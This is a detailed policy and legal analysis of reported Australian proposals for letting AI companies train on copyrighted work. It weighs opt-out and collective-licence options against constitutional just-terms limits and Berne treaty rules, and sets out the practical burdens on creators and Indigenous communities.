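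But the improvement would come from the penalties. Parliament could add penalties and record-keeping duties to the present law and still require companies to ask first. Cash similarly suggested enforcing existing copyright law and making AI companies negotiate with all rights holders. That approach faces the long-tail problem, which may be a good reason to have an exception but doesn't show that the plan isn't one.

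A failure to opt out is also weak evidence of consent when so few small owners use the opt-outs available to them. The industry body UK Music argued in its response to the British consultation that "consent must be obtained, never assumed".

A scheme can charge developers and still be a text and data mining (TDM) exception. The UK government describes a plan in India under which developers would have to pay for a compulsory blanket licence, and comments that it "in effect provides a broad TDM exception". Payment matters more to whether a scheme is the exception that Rowland rejected, because the release described that one as free.

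Cash's description therefore fits the deals-threshold option well, if the report about payment is accurate. It overstates the case against the collective-licence option, which requires payment for use and depends on members' consent. The government can reasonably say that the collective licence was under consideration from the day it rejected the exception.

Neither option fits easily with what Albanese said in July about price. Under the collective-licence option, a society and an AI company would agree a price for the songwriter's work, or the Copyright Tribunal might set it. Under the deals-threshold option, the price of unprotected work would apparently be zero. Under either option, owners would have to protect their work before they could name their own price, whereas today they can name it without taking any steps.

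The parliamentary committee's majority also left room for an opt-out. It wanted creators to keep control and be paid but, as Piper Alderman notes, did not expressly recommend that companies get permission first. It also wanted strong penalties for breaching "technical protections", which would suit a law built around digital protection. In dissent, Pocock opposed opt-out models and argued that AI companies should have to seek permission.

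### Whether control, compensation and certainty conflict

The slides list control, compensation and certainty as principles. A negotiated licence can provide all three for the works it covers, because the owner agrees, the company pays, and both know what they may do. The principles conflict when a company wants certainty about millions of works whose owners it hasn't contacted.

Creators' control and AI companies' certainty conflict most clearly over how an opt-out works. If the songwriter could withdraw her songs at any time, wherever they appeared online, she would have a lot of control, but an AI company would never be sure which songs it could use next. British rights holders asked for broad opt-outs of this kind. AI developers wanted specific signals that their crawlers could read when collecting data. OpenAI warned that later objections would create "a cycle of verification, removal,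 and retraction". If late objections applied only to future models, the company would have certainty about its current model because the songwriter could no longer withdraw her songs from it.

The two options give owners different financial incentives. Under the collective-licence option, an owner who opts out loses a share of the fee. Under the deals-threshold option, staying in apparently earns nothing, and an owner who wants payment has to protect the work and hope that a company makes an offer. An owner who cared only about money should therefore usually opt out under the deals-threshold option, but might well stay in under the collective licence.

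A standard fee is the easiest way to reconcile compensation with certainty. Anthropic has said it wants certainty about what it may owe, and a published rate would provide that. But individual artists would not control the price, which may be why Rowland avoided the question about a flat fee. The UK government expects that finding a payment all sides consider fair would be "challenging".

Rowland said in October 2025 that ruling out an exception gave certainty to creators, who knew that nobody could lawfully train on their work without asking. The slides promise certainty to AI companies as well. For a company, certainty mostly means knowing that it can train without asking, so providing it would take away the certainty Rowland had offered creators.

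Consultation can itself disrupt a market. Britain's Society of Authors complained that the British government's proposals were already harming licence sales by creating uncertainty. An AI company in Australia has a similar reason to wait, since it might soon be able to use work for free that it would have to pay for today. That reason is weaker if the company expects early deals to count towards a threshold.

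### Britain's opt-out proposal

Britain consulted on a similar plan from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The government set out four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, create a broad data mining exception, or create an exception with an opt-out. It preferred the last. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* records officials' original view that existing law did not achieve the aims of control, transparency and access.

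The preferred option would have let anyone copy works for data mining, including commercial AI training, if they had lawful access and the owner had not reserved the right in a machine-readable form. Developers would have had to be more open about their training data, but they would not have had to pay for unreserved work or sign any deals before using it.

The consultation drew 11,520 responses. Of the respondents, 81% preferred to require licences in all cases, 10% preferred the existing law, and 3% supported the opt-out exception. Fewer still wanted a broad exception without an opt-out. (The songwriters' body, the Ivors Academy, has cited 88% support for stronger copyright. That probably comes from an earlier government update, which left out the preferences of people who replied by email.)

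These figures are not a representative measure of public opinion, because people chose whether to respond, most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and many followed templates that campaigners had circulated. According to Stan, Antony Walker of techUK, a technology trade group, told the *Guardian* that rights holders had been very effective at shouting down the debate. The figures do show that organised creators strongly opposed the plan and that few people on the other side were willing to defend it.

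Several developers of large AI models also objected, because they thought that opting out could be made easy and that the exception would then achieve little. Officials could not predict which of two outcomes was more likely. If owners reserved a great deal of work, developers would still need licences, much as they do now. If few owners managed to opt out, the effect would be close to that of a broad exception, and anyone selling a licence would be "competing with free". Experience in the EU suggests that both could happen at once, with large publishers selling licences and small owners supplying their work for nothing.

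On 18 March 2026 the UK technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. The government's main reasons were the strength of the opposition, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in AI and in other countries' laws. It did not permanently rule out an opt-out, and UK Music called on ministers to do so. Australia's refusal had been firmer than Britain's in that respect, but Australia is now the one consulting on opt-outs.

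| | Britain's proposal | Deals-threshold option | Collective-licence option |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must do first | Have lawful access | Strike enough deals | Agree a licence, or perhaps pay a central body |
| Payment for work without an individual deal | None | Apparently none | A share of a collective fee |
| Uses covered | Data mining for any purpose | AI training | AI training |
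| How an owner refuses | Machine-readable reservation | Digital protection | Digital protection |
| Openness about training data | Part of the proposal | Not reported | Not reported |

The deals-threshold option is tougher on AI companies than the British proposal because it would require them to buy some licences before they could train on everything else. The slides also include penalties for ignoring an opt-out, whereas the British consultation asked respondents what the legal consequences should be. For a songwriter without a deal, however, the two plans look nearly the same, and the British objections apply almost as strongly.

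They apply less directly to the collective-licence option, which was not among Britain's four choices. Britain already has a law on extended licences, but no scheme is operating under it. When officials asked about the government's role in licensing, both the creative and the technology industries mostly said it should stay out. Anthropic said that compulsory or collective licensing would "raise many questions and potential problems". Meta warned that pressure to use collective licences would make Britain "highly unattractive" to developers. If those companies take the same view in Australia, they may be less willing to use collective licences than the other option, even though collective licences are easier to reconcile with the government's promises.

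## Constitutional and treaty limits

The government can go back on a promise about copyright, but any law it passes must comply with the Constitution. Section 51(xxxi) lets the federal Parliament make laws for "the acquisition of property on just terms from any State or person". Courts read this as a limit as well as a power, so a federal law that acquires property without just terms is invalid. Treaties are a weaker limit, because an Australian court will apply a clearly worded Act even if it breaches a treaty.

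Australasian Lawyer reports that Rod Sims has raised the possibility that overseas rights holders could challenge the plans in court, arguing that the plans acquire property on unjust terms. The constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey has warned of compensation claims from creators worldwide. A court hearing such a case would have to decide whether copyright is property, whether the law acquires it or only reduces it, whether anyone gains a matching benefit, and whether the terms are just.

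### Losing a right without anyone gaining it

The government would probably concede that copyright is property. In *JT International SA v Commonwealth of Australia* (2012), Chief Justice Robert French wrote that the High Court had long read "property" broadly, and that it includes rights created by statute.

Acquisition is much harder to prove, because an owner who has lost something must also show that someone else gained something from the loss. The gain need not go to the government, so a gain by an AI company would count.

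*JT International* shows that owners can lose a great deal without anyone acquiring their property. A 2011 law required drab packaging for tobacco and banned nearly all trade marks from it, except brand and product names in a prescribed style. JT International and British American Tobacco argued that the law acquired their intellectual property, which for British American Tobacco included copyright in the text and artwork on its packs. The High Court upheld the law by six to one because nobody had acquired the companies' property. The government had stopped them from using their logos but had not started using the logos itself. That reasoning would not help an AI company much, since it wants to copy the songs.

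### The government's best argument

An older case helps the government more. By the 1980s many people were infringing copyright by copying records at home onto blank tapes, but owners could not realistically sue every household. In 1989 Parliament made this copying lawful for private use. It also made sellers of blank tapes pay a levy, which a collecting society would distribute to copyright owners. Tape companies challenged the scheme in *Australian Tape Manufacturers Association v Commonwealth*, which the High Court decided in 1993.

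The tape companies won four to three, because the majority considered the levy a tax that Parliament had put in the wrong kind of Act. But the whole court agreed that the scheme acquired no property from copyright owners (Challis 1994, *Ejecting the Blank Tape Levy*). Allowing home taping only reduced the content of their exclusive rights.

The federal government built on this ruling in a later case about radio royalties. Its *Submissions of the First Defendant* (2011) argued that section 51(xxxi) applies only if somebody acquires something proprietary. The government reasoned that when a law stops treating an act as infringement, people gain a freedom to do it, which is not property. It argued that this is true even if the user has to pay, because "a freedom that is paid for remains a freedom". The submissions also quoted a 1998 judgment in which Justice William Gummow relied on the tape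 case for the same point.

On this argument, the deals-threshold option would be valid even if the Hobart songwriter got nothing, because Parliament would be narrowing her right without transferring any of it. A company that had struck enough deals could train on her 40 songs, but it would own no part of her copyright. It could not sell the songs or stop anyone else from using them, and she could still sue a company that put one in an advertisement.

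### Home taping and commercial training

In the radio case, *Phonographic Performance Company of Australia Limited v Commonwealth of Australia* (2012), the High Court could have reconsidered this argument, but most of the judges did not need to. The Copyright Act 1968 lets radio stations broadcast published recordings without the owner's consent if they pay. It caps the payment at 1% of gross earnings for a commercial broadcaster and half a cent per head of population for the ABC, which was about $110,000 when Australia had 22 million people. Record companies argued that the caps acquired their rights in recordings made before the Act began in May 1969, including some by the Beatles and Slim Dusty.

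All seven judges upheld the caps. They reasoned that the 1968 Act had ended the old copyrights and replaced them with new ones, which were subject to the caps from the start. The caps therefore took nothing away from the new copyrights and never applied to the old ones. The record companies had not challenged the replacement of their old copyrights. A successful challenge might have left them with only those older rights, which lasted for a shorter time.

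Two of the seven, Justices Susan Crennan and Susan Kiefel, also explained why the tape case might not protect every new exception. They attributed the result in that case to the public interest in incidental private use of a new technology, and to the fact that an owner "could not realistically control or practically license" home taping. They contrasted this with use on a commercial scale, for which compulsory schemes often require payment. They wrote that whether a new exception acquires property could depend on its economic effect, the public interest it serves, and whether owners could have licensed the use before.

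On these criteria, AI training looks much more like commercial radio than home taping. Companies train AI for profit on an enormous scale, and the deals that Sims counts show that owners can license it. According to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026), Anthropic described what it understood the government to be considering as "close to a form of statutory authorisation with conditions attached". That description is awkward for the government because the tape law gave a freedom to everyone, whereas only companies that met a threshold would hold this authorisation, which makes it look more like a licence.

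An anonymous forum contributor whom nobody could practically find and license is in a fairly similar position to a record company whose customers taped albums at home. A regional publisher with a licensing manager has a much stronger claim. An exception limited to orphan works would therefore be safer under the Constitution than the deals-threshold option, which covers both kinds of rights holder.

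### The terms for an owner outside every deal

If a court found that the deals-threshold option acquired property, the government would have to show that the terms were just. An owner who was not part of any deal would apparently get no payment, which would be hard to defend as fair when other owners were being paid.

The government could reply that the use of any one small work is worth nothing. The Australian Law Reform Commission made a similar argument about some exceptions for government use, saying it would be difficult to argue that section 51(xxxi) requires payment for uses of material with no market value. This argument might defeat a claim over one forum post. It would be less convincing against the songwriter's claim, because independent labels have already licensed large groups of little-known songs to an AI music company, and even a low value per song is more than nothing.

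The government could also reply that nobody compelled the songwriter to give anything up, because she could have opted out with a few lines of text. This argument would be reasonable if every owner received a notice and could refuse on a simple form. It is weak if she never heard of the rule or if the company copied her song from somebody else's website. It also depends on the assumption that the government may require her to act to keep a right she already has.

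An unpaid owner of work that could have been licensed seems to have the slightly stronger case. The unanimous finding in the tape case still stands, and only two judges suggested narrowing it. But none of the seven judges who decided the 2012 cases is still on the court, and Stephen Gageler, who argued both cases for the government as Solicitor-General, is now Chief Justice. What he argued as an advocate may not be his view as a judge.

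Under the collective-licence option, a non-member could make the same argument about acquisition but would have more trouble showing that the terms were unjust. The record companies in the radio case did not object to compulsory licensing as such and wanted the court to remove only the caps. A fee negotiated by a representative society, with the Copyright Tribunal available to settle disputes, would be fairly easy to defend. The government also argued in that case that the record companies had to prove, and had not proved, that the caps kept them from fair payment.

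The scheme's weak point is that the money may not reach non-members. If the society could not find the songwriter and shared her money among its members, the fee might be fair in total and still give her nothing. The scheme would be easier to defend with a longer claims period or a reserve for late claims, and harder to defend if a statute capped the fee to attract AI companies.

| Question | Deals-threshold option, owner with no deal | Collective-licence option, non-member |
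|---|---|---|
| Is copyright property? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the law acquire it or only reduce it? | Disputed: the tape case favours the government | Disputed for the same reason |
| Who gains a matching benefit? | Each company that reaches the threshold | Each company that gets a licence |
| Are the terms just? | Probably not, if the work has a market value and the owner gets nothing | Probably, if the owner can realistically claim a fair share |

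#### New works and past copying

The constitutional problem mostly concerns work that already exists. In its 2011 submissions, the government argued that a limit that applies to a copyright from its creation takes nothing from the owner, and said the record companies appeared to have conceded this. If a training exception began in July 2027, a song written that August would never have had full protection. Nearly everything a company wanted to train on in 2027 would predate the exception, but that share would fall each year.

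Parliament could try to repeat what it did in 1968 by replacing every existing copyright with a new one that allowed AI training. That would be drastic, and the radio case does not prove that it would work. Justice Dyson Heydon noted that other provisions of the 1968 Act might have extinguished property, but that the record companies' case was not about them.

A law that excused past copying would be riskier still. The owner of an illegally copied work may have a right to sue, and cancelling that right could itself be an acquisition. The ABC, which was on the government's side in the radio case, conceded that section 51(xxxi) could apply to a law nullifying existing claims for copyright infringement. None of the reports of the slides mentions such a law, but creative-industry groups warned Albanese in July that a permit scheme could legitimise past infringements. IMPF (2026), a trade body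 for independent music publishers, published their joint letter.

### What a successful challenge would lead to

Section 51(xxxi) does not in itself give an owner a right to damages from the government. If a court finds that a law acquires property on unjust terms, the law is invalid to that extent. The issue might well come up in an ordinary copyright case, such as a record label suing an AI company for training on its recordings. The company would rely on the new exception, and the label would argue that the exception is invalid. If the label wins, the company has been infringing copyright all along and may owe damages.

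To avoid this, Parliament often adds a safety clause. The Law Reform Commission pointed to section 116AAA of the Copyright Act as a model for a clause requiring compensation if an exception turns out to acquire property unjustly. Such a clause would keep the exception valid and give owners a claim for money instead, which is when Twomey's warning matters most. Parliament would have to specify in the clause whether the government or the AI company paid.

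Section 15 of the tobacco law instead provided that the law did not apply to the extent that it would acquire property on unjust terms. A similar clause in an AI law would save the government money but give AI companies very little certainty, because their permission would not cover works whose owners had a good constitutional claim.

After the two 2012 decisions, the law firm Simpsons advised in *High Court clears the air on plain packaging laws* that anyone considering a new copyright exception must still ask whether it could acquire property on unjust terms. That is sensible advice for a drafter, but it is not a prediction that a challenge would succeed.

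### Why foreign owners could claim

Regulations under the Copyright Act extend Australian protection to works from other treaty countries, so a record label in Warsaw holds both Australian and Polish copyright in its recordings. Under an opt-out exception, an AI company could train in Queensland on recordings from anywhere if their owners had not opted out, unless Parliament limited the exception to Australian work. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that Polish record producers have joined the Australian campaign for this reason. News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories fear that Australia could become a place to "launder infringement worldwide".

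Section 51(xxxi) protects property taken from any "person", and its wording doesn't limit this to Australians. The High Court ruled on the merits of an argument by JT International, a Swiss company. Sims and Twomey are therefore right to consider overseas creators, since most material on the web comes from outside Australia, and so would most potential claims.

Exposure depends on how many works a company copies in Australia and how much a court values the use of each. In a hypothetical case, a company copies 50 million foreign works there and a court values the training use at $2 each, or $100 million in total. A label with 4 million recordings could claim $8 million and would consider suing, but a foreign songwriter with 40 songs could claim only $80 and would not sue without a class action. The serious claims would probably come from large catalogue owners, many of whom would already have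 digitally protected their work or signed deals, which reduces the exposure further.

If the deals-threshold option covers only Australian material, as Information Age reports, foreign copyright owners would have little to object to, but Australian owners would have less control over their work in Australia than American or Polish owners would have over theirs. AI companies would also have to sort their training data by nationality and would still need permission to use most of it.

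### Whether a fund would be a tax

The tape case is also relevant because the press has reported a plan for AI companies to pay into a fund or central body. Section 55 of the Constitution requires a law imposing taxation to deal only with that subject. The rule protects the Senate, which can reject a tax bill but cannot amend it. Without the rule, the Senate might have to accept unrelated measures along with the tax.

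Under the classic definition, a tax is a compulsory payment that a public authority exacts for public purposes and that is not a fee for services. The government argued in 1993 that the tape levy was not a tax because it went to a private collecting society to compensate copyright owners. Three judges agreed, but the majority found that the levy had a public purpose because it offered "a solution to a complex problem of public importance". The majority also rejected Parliament's name for the levy, "royalty". In the majority's view, a true royalty is a payment for exercising a right, and depends on how much the payer takes or copies or how often the payer uses the right. The sellers of blank tapes got no right in return for the levy.

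Payments into the government-managed fund that Mondaq described in July, made in exchange for access to training data, could count as licence fees rather than taxes, because the company paying would itself get permission to train and could avoid the fee by not training in Australia. The case for a licence fee would be stronger if the amount rose with the quantity of work copied. A flat annual subscription is harder to classify. If the law permitted training anyway and charged every large AI company or data centre to support artists, the charge would almost certainly be a tax.

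A tax is not unconstitutional in itself, and Parliament could put it in a separate Act, which is routine. But in 1993 the majority held that the levy could not be separated from the rest of the scheme, so the right to tape at home was invalid too. An AI law with the same defect could take away the companies' permission to train as well as the creators' money.

Calling the payment a tax would not settle whether owners receive just terms. The majority held that section 51(xxxi) does not require just terms for the people who pay a tax. That holding does not establish that grants to other artists would be just terms for an owner whose work a company had used.

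### Whether digital protection is a formality

The Berne Convention is the main international copyright treaty, and Australia and nearly every other country belong to it. Article 5(2) provides that the enjoyment and exercise of copyright "shall not be subject to any formality". The drafters wanted authors to be protected abroad without registering in every country. The rule covers copyright notices as well as registration. Before the United States joined the convention in 1989, a publisher could lose American copyright by leaving the © notice off a book.

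A duty to put a "no training" notice on a website looks rather like that old © rule. The songwriter would lose a valuable part of her right unless she put the correct words in the correct place. Article 5(2) protects the exercise of copyright as well as its existence, so her continued ownership of the songs would not fully answer the objection. A central register would be the clearest breach, because she would have to apply to an official list before she could refuse. A paywall is less like a formality because it physically controls access, but a law that made her build one to keep her rights would raise the same objection.

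The Berne Convention itself contains an opt-out, which supports the case that an opt-out scheme for AI training could comply with it. Article 10*bis* lets countries allow the press to reproduce certain articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Owners' groups can answer that the drafters needed a special rule to do this, and that the rule covers only a small class of articles. Still, it shows that the drafters did not regard every requirement to reserve rights as a banned formality.

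No other government has brought a formal treaty complaint about the EU's opt-out for data mining, which has existed since 2019. This is weak evidence that the opt-out complies with treaties, because governments with broad AI exceptions of their own have little reason to complain.

A stronger defence is that the bar on formalities protects only the rights that the treaty guarantees. Whether requiring owners to post an opt-out notice breaches the treaty then depends largely on whether the exception would be lawful without the opt-out. If it would be, the opt-out gives owners something beyond their treaty rights, and Australia can require a notice for it. Otherwise, owners already have a treaty right to refuse, and making them post a notice to use it looks very much like a formality.

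### The three-step test

Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention allows an exception to the right of copying only if it is limited to certain special cases, does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and does not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Article 13 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property, applies nearly the same test to all the exclusive rights in copyright.

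The IMPF letter says a permit and a fund would fail the test, and News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories say the later proposals would breach several treaties. Neither letter works through the steps. The signatories also have an interest in the answer, so their claims need checking.

The main guidance on "certain special cases" is a WTO panel decision from 2000 on an American law that let many businesses play radio and television music to their customers without paying. The panel required an exception to be clearly defined and narrow, and found this one too broad because it covered most bars and restaurants and nearly half of all shops. An exception for every unprotected work on the web, in every art form and for any commercial model, does not sound narrow. The government could reply that it would allow only one use, AI training, by a small number of qualifying companies. But a few companies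 do much of the world's training, so that limit may not narrow the exception much.

"Normal exploitation" means the ways owners ordinarily make money from a work, including ways that are likely to become important. The panel asked whether free use would compete with those and deprive owners of significant income. The deals-threshold option is most vulnerable on this test, because AI licensing is already a real market and the option would let companies use for free works they might otherwise license. The option also relies on that market, since it requires some deals first. It is easiest to defend for works that nobody would ever license individually, but it is not limited to those.

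The last step allows some harm to owners as long as it is not unreasonable, and payment can affect whether it is. The conference that adopted this test in 1967 discussed photocopying, and its report suggested that fairly extensive copying by industrial firms might be acceptable if the law required fair payment. A non-member who received a share of a properly negotiated fee would have a much weaker complaint than an owner who received nothing. But payment cannot satisfy every legitimate interest. Some owners, as the IMPF letter points out, refuse for reasons other than price, such as protecting a brand or culturally significant First Nations work, so a good opt-out would help them more than a larger fee.

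The deals-threshold option would probably fail at least the second step. The collective-licence option is more likely to pass because owners are paid and can opt out. Supporters could also argue that the test does not apply to it because it is a way of managing copyright, not an exception to it. That argument depends on a representative society negotiating the licence.

### Who could enforce the treaties

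These treaty rules mainly protect foreign works. Berne leaves protection in a work's country of origin to that country's own law, so the Hobart songwriter could not object under Berne if Australia imposed a formality on her. Berne covers songs and other authors' works, but the Polish label's recordings fall under separate treaties that protect record producers and have their own rules on exceptions and formalities.

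A fund that paid only Australians would also raise a treaty problem. Treaty countries must generally treat foreign authors at least as well as their own, a rule known as national treatment. The IMPF argues in its letter that such a fund would breach every copyright treaty and free trade agreement Australia has joined. "Every" may be an exaggeration, but the basic objection is sound if the fund is meant as payment for using everyone's work. Australia has more freedom to support its own artists through ordinary grants. The government must therefore choose between sharing the fund worldwide, which could leave little for Australians, and keeping the money in Australia, which would leave foreign copyright owners unpaid.

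Only a government can bring a WTO case against Australia, so a foreign label would have to persuade its own government to do so. The United States could also complain under its free trade agreement with Australia, which contains a similar three-step test, but it might be reluctant to complain about AI training when one of its own courts has found training on books to be fair use.

Even a government that wins a dispute may get little. After the United States lost the case about music in bars and shops, arbitrators valued the harm to European copyright owners at about €1.2 million a year. The United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years and never repealed the exemption.

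## Who would carry the work, the cost and the risk

Few rights holders will bring a constitutional case or persuade a government to start a trade dispute. For most, either proposal would mainly change who does routine tasks, from finding out that the rule exists to dividing the money.

The table shows who would have to do each job. "Probably" marks an inference from how the options work, and "undecided" marks a point that no press account of the slides settles.

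| Task | Present law | Deals-threshold option | Collective-licence option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the rule | AI company, which must know that it needs permission | Every rights holder who might object | Every rights holder who might object; the society would probably advertise |
| Marking work | Nobody | Rights holder | Rights holder |
| Watching for copies | Rights holder | Rights holder; undecided whether a regulator would help | Rights holder for protected work; probably the society for the rest |
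| Proving a breach | Rights holder | Undecided: rights holder, regulator or AI company | Undecided: rights holder, regulator or AI company |
| Negotiating | AI company and each rights holder | AI company and enough rights holders, then owners of protected work it wants | AI company and society, or nobody if a central body charges a standard fee |
| Dividing money | Each rights holder, under its contracts with creators | The same for rights holders with deals; apparently no money for the rest | Society or central body |
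| Bearing legal uncertainty | AI company that trains in Australia | Rights holder, on whether its protection counts; AI company, on whether it has qualified | Rights holder, on whether its protection counts; AI company and society, on whether the licence binds non-members |

Under present law, rights holders already have to watch for copies and prove infringement, and they do it badly because they can see so little of what is copied. Tone Deaf's *Australian Music Industry Unites to Fight AI Copyright Threat* reports that *The Atlantic*, an American magazine, found millions of Australian and New Zealand musical works in four datasets allegedly used to train AI models. The songwriters had not known their works were there. The options would leave those jobs largely with rights holders, unless Parliament adds inspections or record-keeping duties. Rights holders would also have to learn the rule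 and mark their work.

An opt-out would also make proof more complicated. A rights holder now has to show that a company copied the work in Australia without permission. Under an opt-out, somebody would also have to show whether the work was digitally protected on the day the company collected it, which could be years before the dispute. A defendant who relies on a copyright exception normally has to prove that it applies, so the AI company might have to prove that the work was unprotected. But the slides reportedly rely on penalties, and whoever seeks a penalty normally has to prove the breach.

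### A photographer with pictures on forty websites

A freelance photographer might have 800 pictures on forty websites. One site is her own, and the others belong to photo agencies, newspapers, architects and cafés that hired her, and a few people who copied her work without asking.

According to the reported slides, she would have to digitally protect any picture she wanted to keep out of training. She can do that herself on one site. If writing to each of the other 39 operators and checking the result took half an hour, the work would take 19.5 hours, worth nearly $2,000 at $100 an hour. She would need to check again whenever a client rebuilt its website.

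Even then, she might not succeed. Suppose each picture is on her own site and three others, and four in five operators do what she asks. If they decide independently, about half of her pictures would still be unprotected on at least one site. How much this matters depends on whether an objection covers every copy of a picture or only one, which is undecided. If it covered every copy and she could lodge it once, she might finish in an afternoon.

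Under the deals-threshold option, she would apparently earn nothing from unprotected pictures. Protecting them would give her something to sell, but an AI company is unlikely to negotiate with someone who has only 800 pictures, so she would mostly be paying for the ability to refuse AI training on them.

Under the collective-licence option, she would be owed a share of the fee. At an invented rate of 50 cents per picture per year, that would be $400 a year. The society would still have to match the pictures to her. Websites often remove the name and copyright details that photographers put in image files, so she would probably have to send the society a catalogue of her work.

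A photographer may not own the copyright in all of her pictures. In Australia, a client who commissions a wedding or family portrait usually owns the copyright unless the contract says otherwise. The couple would then have to opt their wedding photographs out of AI training, and few would think to do it.

If a company ignored an artist's opt-out, suing over one picture would cost far more than she could win. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* describes a possible small claims forum for lower-value infringements, which the government has asked its reference group to consider. Suing there would be cheaper, but she would still need evidence that the company had copied her picture. *Copyright Amendment Bill and the National AI Plan*, from the visual artists' association NAVA, points out that the government's first National AI Plan relies on voluntary transparency. If AI companies don't disclose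 what they copied, a cheaper forum won't help her much.

### A regional newspaper

A regional newspaper is better placed to mark its work because most of it is on one website that the publisher controls. Damian Morgan, the president of Country Press Australia, still objects that a small newsroom can't employ engineers "to block every AI crawler and prove that silence wasn't consent". He is right that a small newsroom can't do this for crawlers it doesn't know about, and he is right about the difficulty of proof. But if a robots.txt notice counts as protection, a newspaper can refuse the best-known training crawlers with a few lines of text. Country Press Australia could write those lines once and send them to all its members.

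Members would still have to install the protection. Morgan suggests that one agreement with his association could cover hundreds of newspapers. If 90 of its roughly 240 papers failed to protect their sites, a company that had qualified under the deals-threshold option could train on those papers without paying, and the association could sell licences for only about 150. Morgan argues that no company should get access to a paper's journalism "simply because it struck a deal with somebody else", but the slides, as reported, would allow that.

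His main commercial complaint, though, is that AI systems give readers the paper's journalism inside their own platforms, so the readers stop visiting the paper. That mostly happens when an AI assistant looks up current news to answer a question, whereas the reported options are about training. A company could qualify to train on ten years of council reports and still need permission to reproduce today's. Parliament would have to define "training" carefully to separate the two uses. If it did, the paper would keep control of its current news, which is probably its most saleable product, although a model trained on its archive might still answer some questions about the town.

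Under the collective-licence option, Copyright Agency, which licenses text, might sell the paper's work, though the publisher might prefer Country Press Australia to negotiate. According to press reports, the publisher could leave the society's licence only by using digital protection. It would therefore have to block AI training before it could choose a different seller, even if it had no objection to training. Country Press Australia might itself qualify as a "rights holder organisation", which could perhaps let it license papers that had never joined it.

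### A large record label

For a large label, protecting its work is an ordinary business expense. It already has lawyers and contracts with the streaming services that carry its recordings, and it could add a "no training" term to those contracts as they come up for renewal. If this cost $500,000 for 2 million recordings, the label would pay 25 cents per recording. The photographer would pay about $2.40 per picture for less reliable protection.

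The label could also gain from the deals-threshold option, because an AI company might need the label's catalogue to qualify. The label could digitally protect its recordings, sell access to them, and keep suing companies that ignored the protection. Its main worry would be copies outside its control, such as songs in videos fans uploaded. Under the collective-licence option, it could opt out and negotiate its own price, or stay in if the society offered more.

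The proposals would not necessarily give singers control over their recordings. If a singer has signed over the copyright in a recording to a label, the label could go against the singer's wishes by either opting out of the collective licence or licensing the recording for training, unless their contract prevents it. The slides reportedly promise control and compensation, but it is unclear from press accounts whether creators who no longer own their work would get either.

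### Indigenous cultural knowledge

According to International Business Times UK, the slides include a promise of protections for Indigenous cultural knowledge. No press account explains what the protections would be, who would enforce them, or whether they would cover knowledge that copyright doesn't protect.

An ordinary opt-out is a poor fit even where copyright applies, because the copyright and the knowledge may belong to different people. An anthropologist who recorded an elder telling a story in 1975 may own the recording, while the story belongs to the elder's community. If the anthropologist didn't opt out, the community couldn't do so itself because it would have no copyright in the recording.

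The Federal Court ruled on a related problem in 1998, in a case about fabric that copied a painting by the Ganalbingu artist John Bulun Bulun. It held that he alone owned the copyright, but that he owed his clan a duty not to exploit the painting in a way that went against their customary law. If he breached that duty, the clan could take action against him. Under an opt-out, an artist in that position might owe it to the clan to protect every copy online, which would be an even heavier burden than the photographer's.

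Indigenous organisations object to the default itself. Lilly Brown, a Gumbaynggirr woman who runs the Aboriginal publishing house Magabala Books, says Meta recently scraped 37 of the publisher's titles to train AI models without the authors' knowledge. *Indigenous creatives facing ‘double colonisation’ at the hands of AI* (2026), from Australia's Indigenous broadcaster, NITV, quotes one of those authors in its title. Magabala began in the 1980s in response to outsiders taking First Nations stories without permission or payment.

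Brown argues that technology companies should carry the responsibility, because First Nations organisations lack resources. English is the third, fourth or fifth language of some Magabala creators, and some have poor internet access. The photographer needs three days to protect her work, but someone who is rarely online may never learn that they need to opt out.

The government is separately consulting on laws for Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP), which includes stories, performances and knowledge of sacred sites as well as physical objects. Brown told NITV that ICIP "requires free, prior and informed consent" and that an opt-out could undermine the new laws before they start. The two do seem to conflict, because prior consent means that a community agrees before anyone uses its knowledge, while under both options silence counts as permission. A collecting society can't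 give that consent, because it represents copyright owners, who may not be the people with authority over the knowledge.

Timing makes the problem worse. NITV reports that the ICIP laws have no timeline, while the government has promised AI legislation for next year. If the opt-out started first, companies could train on cultural material for years before the stronger ICIP laws applied, and they could not easily remove it from a finished model. The government's First Nations Digital Inclusion Advisory Group told the parliamentary inquiry that AI is already eroding Indigenous control and that the lack of clear protection in copyright law makes this worse.

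Parliament could exclude cultural material from both options unless the right community agrees. AI companies would then need a way to recognise that material. A public list would help with well-known stories and designs, but it could expose knowledge that only certain people are supposed to have. An Indigenous body could instead inspect training records in confidence. That would leave less work for individual communities if the body were funded and the companies kept usable records.

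### What AI companies, societies and the government would take on

AI companies would still have to do some of the work. They would have to pay for licences and check for opt-outs under either option, and they would face penalties for mistakes.

AI companies could keep some of the necessary evidence cheaply. If a crawler saved one kilobyte with each page, recording the date, the address and any opt-out notice it found, the records for 100 million pages would take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Keeping these records would be harder for data that a company had bought, or had collected before the law began, but for new crawling it would cost far less than making each rights holder reconstruct a website's history.

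In return, companies would get the certainty they have asked for. The many small rights holders are not an especially large threat in court because Australian law, unlike American law, sets no minimum damages per work. A songwriter whose song would have earned a few dollars in licence fees has little reason to sue. But a company planning to spend billions can't sensibly tell its investors that it is breaking the law and expects few people to complain. It could also face a court order against a model that was expensive to train. Legal permission would remove both problems for the works it covered.

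ARIA's *Australia's creators are not a tech subsidy* objects that creators would be absorbing the technology companies' legal liability "before they float on the stock market". This is a largely fair description of the deals-threshold option, since owners without deals would lose a possible claim and apparently get nothing for it. It is less fair to the collective-licence option. Screenrights presents its version of that model as an exchange in which developers get an "authorised indemnity from infringement" and owners get paid and keep their autonomy.

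Someone would have to set up that exchange. In *AI companies want copyright exemptions*, Graeme Austin (2025), a law professor in Wellington, New Zealand, writes that licensing bodies would need different licences for different kinds of AI firms, payments in proportion to use, and systems for monitoring and accountability. He concedes that none of this is cheap or easy, but argues that having something to sell is the best reason to invest in these systems.

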